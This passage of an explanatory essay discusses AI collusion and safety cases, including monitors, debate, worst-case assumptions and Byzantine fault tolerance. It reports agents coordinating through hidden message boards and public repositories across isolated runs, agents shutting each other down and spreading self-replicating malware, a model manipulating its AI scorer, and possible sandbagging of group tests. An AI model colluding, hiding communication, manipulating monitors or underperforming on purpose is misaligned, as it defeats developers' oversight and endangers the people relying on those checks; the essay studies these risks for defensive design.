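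A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose 0.1% of an AI's actions are bad, it takes 1,000 actions per run, and sabotage requires five bad actions. Each run then contains one bad action on average. If bad actions occur independently, a single run has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five, and the chance that at least one of ten isolated runs does so is 3.6%. If the ten runs can build on each other's bad actions, they have ten between them on average, and the chance of reaching five is 97%.

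Buhl and colleagues write that the isolation could fail if the AI interferes with the reset, or if its copies coordinate without contact because they reason alike. Events in 2026 made failures of isolation seem less remote. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents set up a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared it without realising what it was, and the agents eventually built another. He also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. Those agents could reach the internet, which the proposed data centre is supposed to prevent, but OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents.

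Collusion could also occur elsewhere in the sketch. The judge is a model too, and it might misrepresent human judgement, "perhaps in collusion with the system we are training". Buhl and colleagues would try to show that the judge isn't capable of such deception, though they doubt this argument would work for a very capable judge. The company also uses a second copy of the AI to advise its researchers, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the adviser and the research agent aren't secretly coordinating.

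The two debaters could also collude by avoiding a strong counterargument that they don't want people to learn. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a case of "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One check they suggest is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. They say they don't yet know how to rule the problem out, and they don't think anyone could make a strong safety case from the sketch with current techniques.

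The company runs several debates on each paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them, which raises the same question as the three checkers. Repeating the debate protects against bad luck but much less against a bias in the judge, because the same judge has the same bias in every debate.

Hammond and colleagues wrote that safety schemes in which AIs check each other are "immediately undermined by the presence of collusion". They mentioned Drexler's view that restricting communication, training data and objectives would prevent collusion, but found very few studies of whether the schemes are robust. Two years after Drexler's online debate with Yudkowsky, researchers had begun to set out what such a study would need to estimate.

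### Estimating the risk from groups

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* that developers divide everything they deploy into small subsystems, such as an agent and the watchdog model that monitors it, and estimate the chance that each subsystem causes a catastrophe on its own. Developers "must also estimate the probability that interactions between AI subsystems cause unacceptable outcomes".

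If each of n subsystems has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula for AIs that act alone, partly because developers can respond to a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the developer catches 19% of attempts, and the remaining 80% fail unnoticed. If the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches one, the chance that an attempt succeeds first is

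1% / (1% + 19%) = 5%.

This assumes that the AIs learn nothing from failed attempts that go unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues suggest accounting for such learning by giving the AIs some practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

AIs that act together can take away the developer's chance to respond. If 100 AIs each make an attempt at the same moment, with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Clymer and colleagues call simultaneous attempts a "blitzkrieg". They also consider a strike, in which AIs that run hospitals or power grids threaten to stop working, and a "hivemind", in which many AIs pool their knowledge to do what none of them could do alone.

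Developers would estimate whether AIs could carry out a plan to collude and whether they would want to. A simultaneous attack needs a signal to start, so developers could monitor the AIs' messages and estimate how many illicit ones might get through. They could also measure how well 10, 100 and 1,000 AIs perform a dangerous task together. They could examine a random sample of the AIs individually to find out whether they are waiting for an opportunity to attack.

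Sampling individual AIs is less informative if their intentions depend on their peers, since an AI might behave well alone and then follow others into bad behavior. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by also discussing harmful instructions and ideas that spread from one AI to another. They suggest showing that the AIs have "decorrelated vulnerabilities", so that whatever corrupts one is unlikely to corrupt many.

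Anthropic has since made an argument of this kind about a real model. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) claims that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine the tests Anthropic uses to look for dangerous goals. One of the seven headings under that claim is "Limited opportunity for collusion". Anthropic used the same heading in another report that month.

Safety cases can sensibly focus on whether agents have the opportunity to collude, because a company knows more about what its agents can send each other than about what they want. But the company has to revise the argument whenever it gives its agents new communication channels or more work. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 heavily, sometimes without a person directing it, and planned to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

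### Changes after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in safety cases that rely mainly on a model having no lasting goals. In February, Anthropic had said it didn't believe Opus 4.6 had dangerous "coherent goals", meaning goals it would pursue across many situations. Anderson argues that agents without any such goal can still misbehave together, because they may pick up an idea from each other or all be influenced by something in a shared code base or website.

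In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic discussed misbehaviour that depends on the situation. Anderson finds the report thoughtful and its estimates of present risk broadly reasonable. But he thinks it underestimates how widely such failures could spread at once, and he expects many of its arguments to stop working as models improve and train together more. He adds that correlated failures are less dangerous than a coordinated plot.

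He advises always using a different model for the monitor than for the agent it watches, which is already usual, and ideally one from a different model family, which is rarer. In an online discussion of how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, someone involved in the work agreed that collusion was a concern and needed measuring. They thought it made sense for now to use mainly the strongest models as monitors, but said that several monitors, including older models, checked each agent's work. An older model from the same company may be harder for a new agent to collude with, but it probably misses more and may have learned from much of the same data.

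The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. The investigations should establish whether different instances colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Researchers would need to rerun the models in similar situations. They could then vary what each agent knows about the others, which is the most direct way to distinguish collusion from parallel behaviour.

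Anthropic had cybersecurity incidents of its own, which it believes wouldn't have happened if its test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. By September it had increased monitoring, strengthened those environments and set requirements for outside partners that test its models without the usual safeguards. It added that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. Having several layers makes the company less dependent on isolation. But as with the three checkers, three layers that each stop 90% of attacks reduce the risk to 0.1% only if they fail independently.

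### The case for assuming the worst

Other authors assume that AIs will collude or do something equally harmful. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that "individually aligned agents converge to collusive equilibria" in ways that tests of single agents can't detect. It proposes monitoring, rewards and penalties, set out in a public "governance graph" that specifies who may do what and the penalties for breaking a rule. Its evidence includes experiments in which language models divided markets between them. The claim is too strong as a general prediction, since many mixed groups of sellers came closer to competing than to charging monopoly prices, but it is easier to defend as a premise for designing rules.

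People who assume the worst case usually aren't predicting it. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where their judge will make mistakes or what those mistakes would lead to, so they "conservatively assume that each error results in the worst-case outcome", as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it. When Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards would contain AI systems, they likewise assume that some of the systems will pursue their "best available strategy" for causing a catastrophe, and ask whether the safeguards would still hold.

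A safety case that holds even if the AIs collude has an advantage over a forecast of whether they will. AIs able to collude might also be able to hide it, for example by performing badly when a developer tests what they can do as a group, so a record without collusion is weak evidence that they won't collude. The safety case doesn't depend on that record or on knowing what the AIs want. The developer also doesn't have to settle whether copies of a model would cooperate without communicating.

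A developer that assumes AI systems always collude may reject designs that would have worked. Suppose human inspectors miss 30% of faults, and the developer will release software only if fewer than 5% get through. It adds two AI reviewers that each miss 10%. If all the errors are independent, only 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3% of faults get through. But if the developer assumes that the reviewers always collude, it can't count on them to catch any faults, so its estimate goes back to 30% and it has to reject the design.

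Let c be the share of faults that the two reviewers agree to hide. The design meets the limit as long as

c × 30% + (1 − c) × 0.3% ≤ 5%,

which means c can be as high as about 16%. If the true figure is 2%, fewer than 1% of faults get through, and the worst-case assumption has cost the company a design that was safe enough.

Someone who prefers the worst-case assumption would object that the company may have measured the 2% on ordinary mistakes, which the reviewers have little reason to hide. If an AI deliberately plants a fault that also benefits other AIs, c could be close to 100% for that fault. This objection is good when a single hidden fault could be catastrophic, but much weaker when a company is checking routine software and can repair whatever gets through.

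Focusing on collusion can also lead designers to neglect other ways a group of AIs can fail. Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different goals in one shared code base, such as converting it to different programming languages. According to Anderson, the agents often tried to stop or shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. They endangered the project by not cooperating, so Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only failure to prevent.

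An agent can also attack its overseer. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another AI, and never when it believed the scorer was a person. The scorer gained nothing from the manipulation, so giving the two models opposed goals would not have helped.

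### Limiting how many can collude

Computer scientists have long designed systems on the assumption that some machines, but not all, may collude. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the computers in a partly faulty network to Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A faulty machine may lie, tell different machines different things and coordinate perfectly with all the other faulty ones. The designer allows for all of this but assumes a limit on the number of faulty machines.

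A network with f faulty machines typically needs at least 3f + 1 machines in total. The reason is easiest to see when messages can arrive late. If there are n machines, f of them may never answer, so the others have to be able to decide after n − f answers. But the missing answers may come from honest machines that are merely slow, in which case f of the answers that did arrive are lies. The honest answers outnumber the lies only if

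n − 2f > f,

so n has to be greater than 3f. Ten machines can therefore cope with three traitors but not with four.

A company with AI reviewers can use a simpler version of the same idea. Suppose at most f of its n reviewers collude and the rest always judge correctly. If the company stops a release only when at least f + 1 reviewers object, the colluders can't block a sound release on their own. The honest reviewers can still stop a faulty release if there are at least f + 1 of them. This requires n ≥ 2f + 1, so five reviewers are enough to handle two colluders, however well those two coordinate.

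Justifying the limit is the hard part. If all five reviewers are copies of one model, whatever corrupts one may corrupt them all, so there is little support for a limit of two. Using reviewers from five developers supports it better, though they may still share training data. Hammond and colleagues suggest recording which AI systems depend on the same data, tools and models. These records would help a company decide how many of its reviewers could fail together. If the company can't rule out that all five collude, no voting rule will help, and it needs a check that doesn't rely on them.

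The Byzantine approach also has trouble with machines that are merely selfish. Suppose people store backup copies of each other's files, and each wants to use the others' disks without offering space on their own. If the designer has to count every selfish machine as a traitor, there will usually be far more traitors than the system can tolerate. In 2005, Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues proposed the BAR model, named after its three types of machine. Byzantine machines may do anything, altruistic ones follow the rules, and rational ones break the rules if they gain by it. The designer assumes a limit only on the number of Byzantine machines, and makes following the rules worthwhile for the rational ones.

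This suits AI reviewers better than assuming that they are all loyal or all traitors. A company could plan for two reviewers that do whatever causes the most harm, and reward the others so that reporting faults is each one's best option. But those rewards rely on a Nash equilibrium, which ensures only that no reviewer gains by breaking the rules alone. Two rational reviewers might still gain by breaking them together, and the company would then have to count both towards the two harmful reviewers it planned for.

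It would also have to count reviewers that don't respond to incentives, like the pairs in Cahyono's experiment that kept accepting unverified work after the reward ended. Such agents aren't rational in the BAR sense, so the company can't rely on a better reward to make them follow the rules again.
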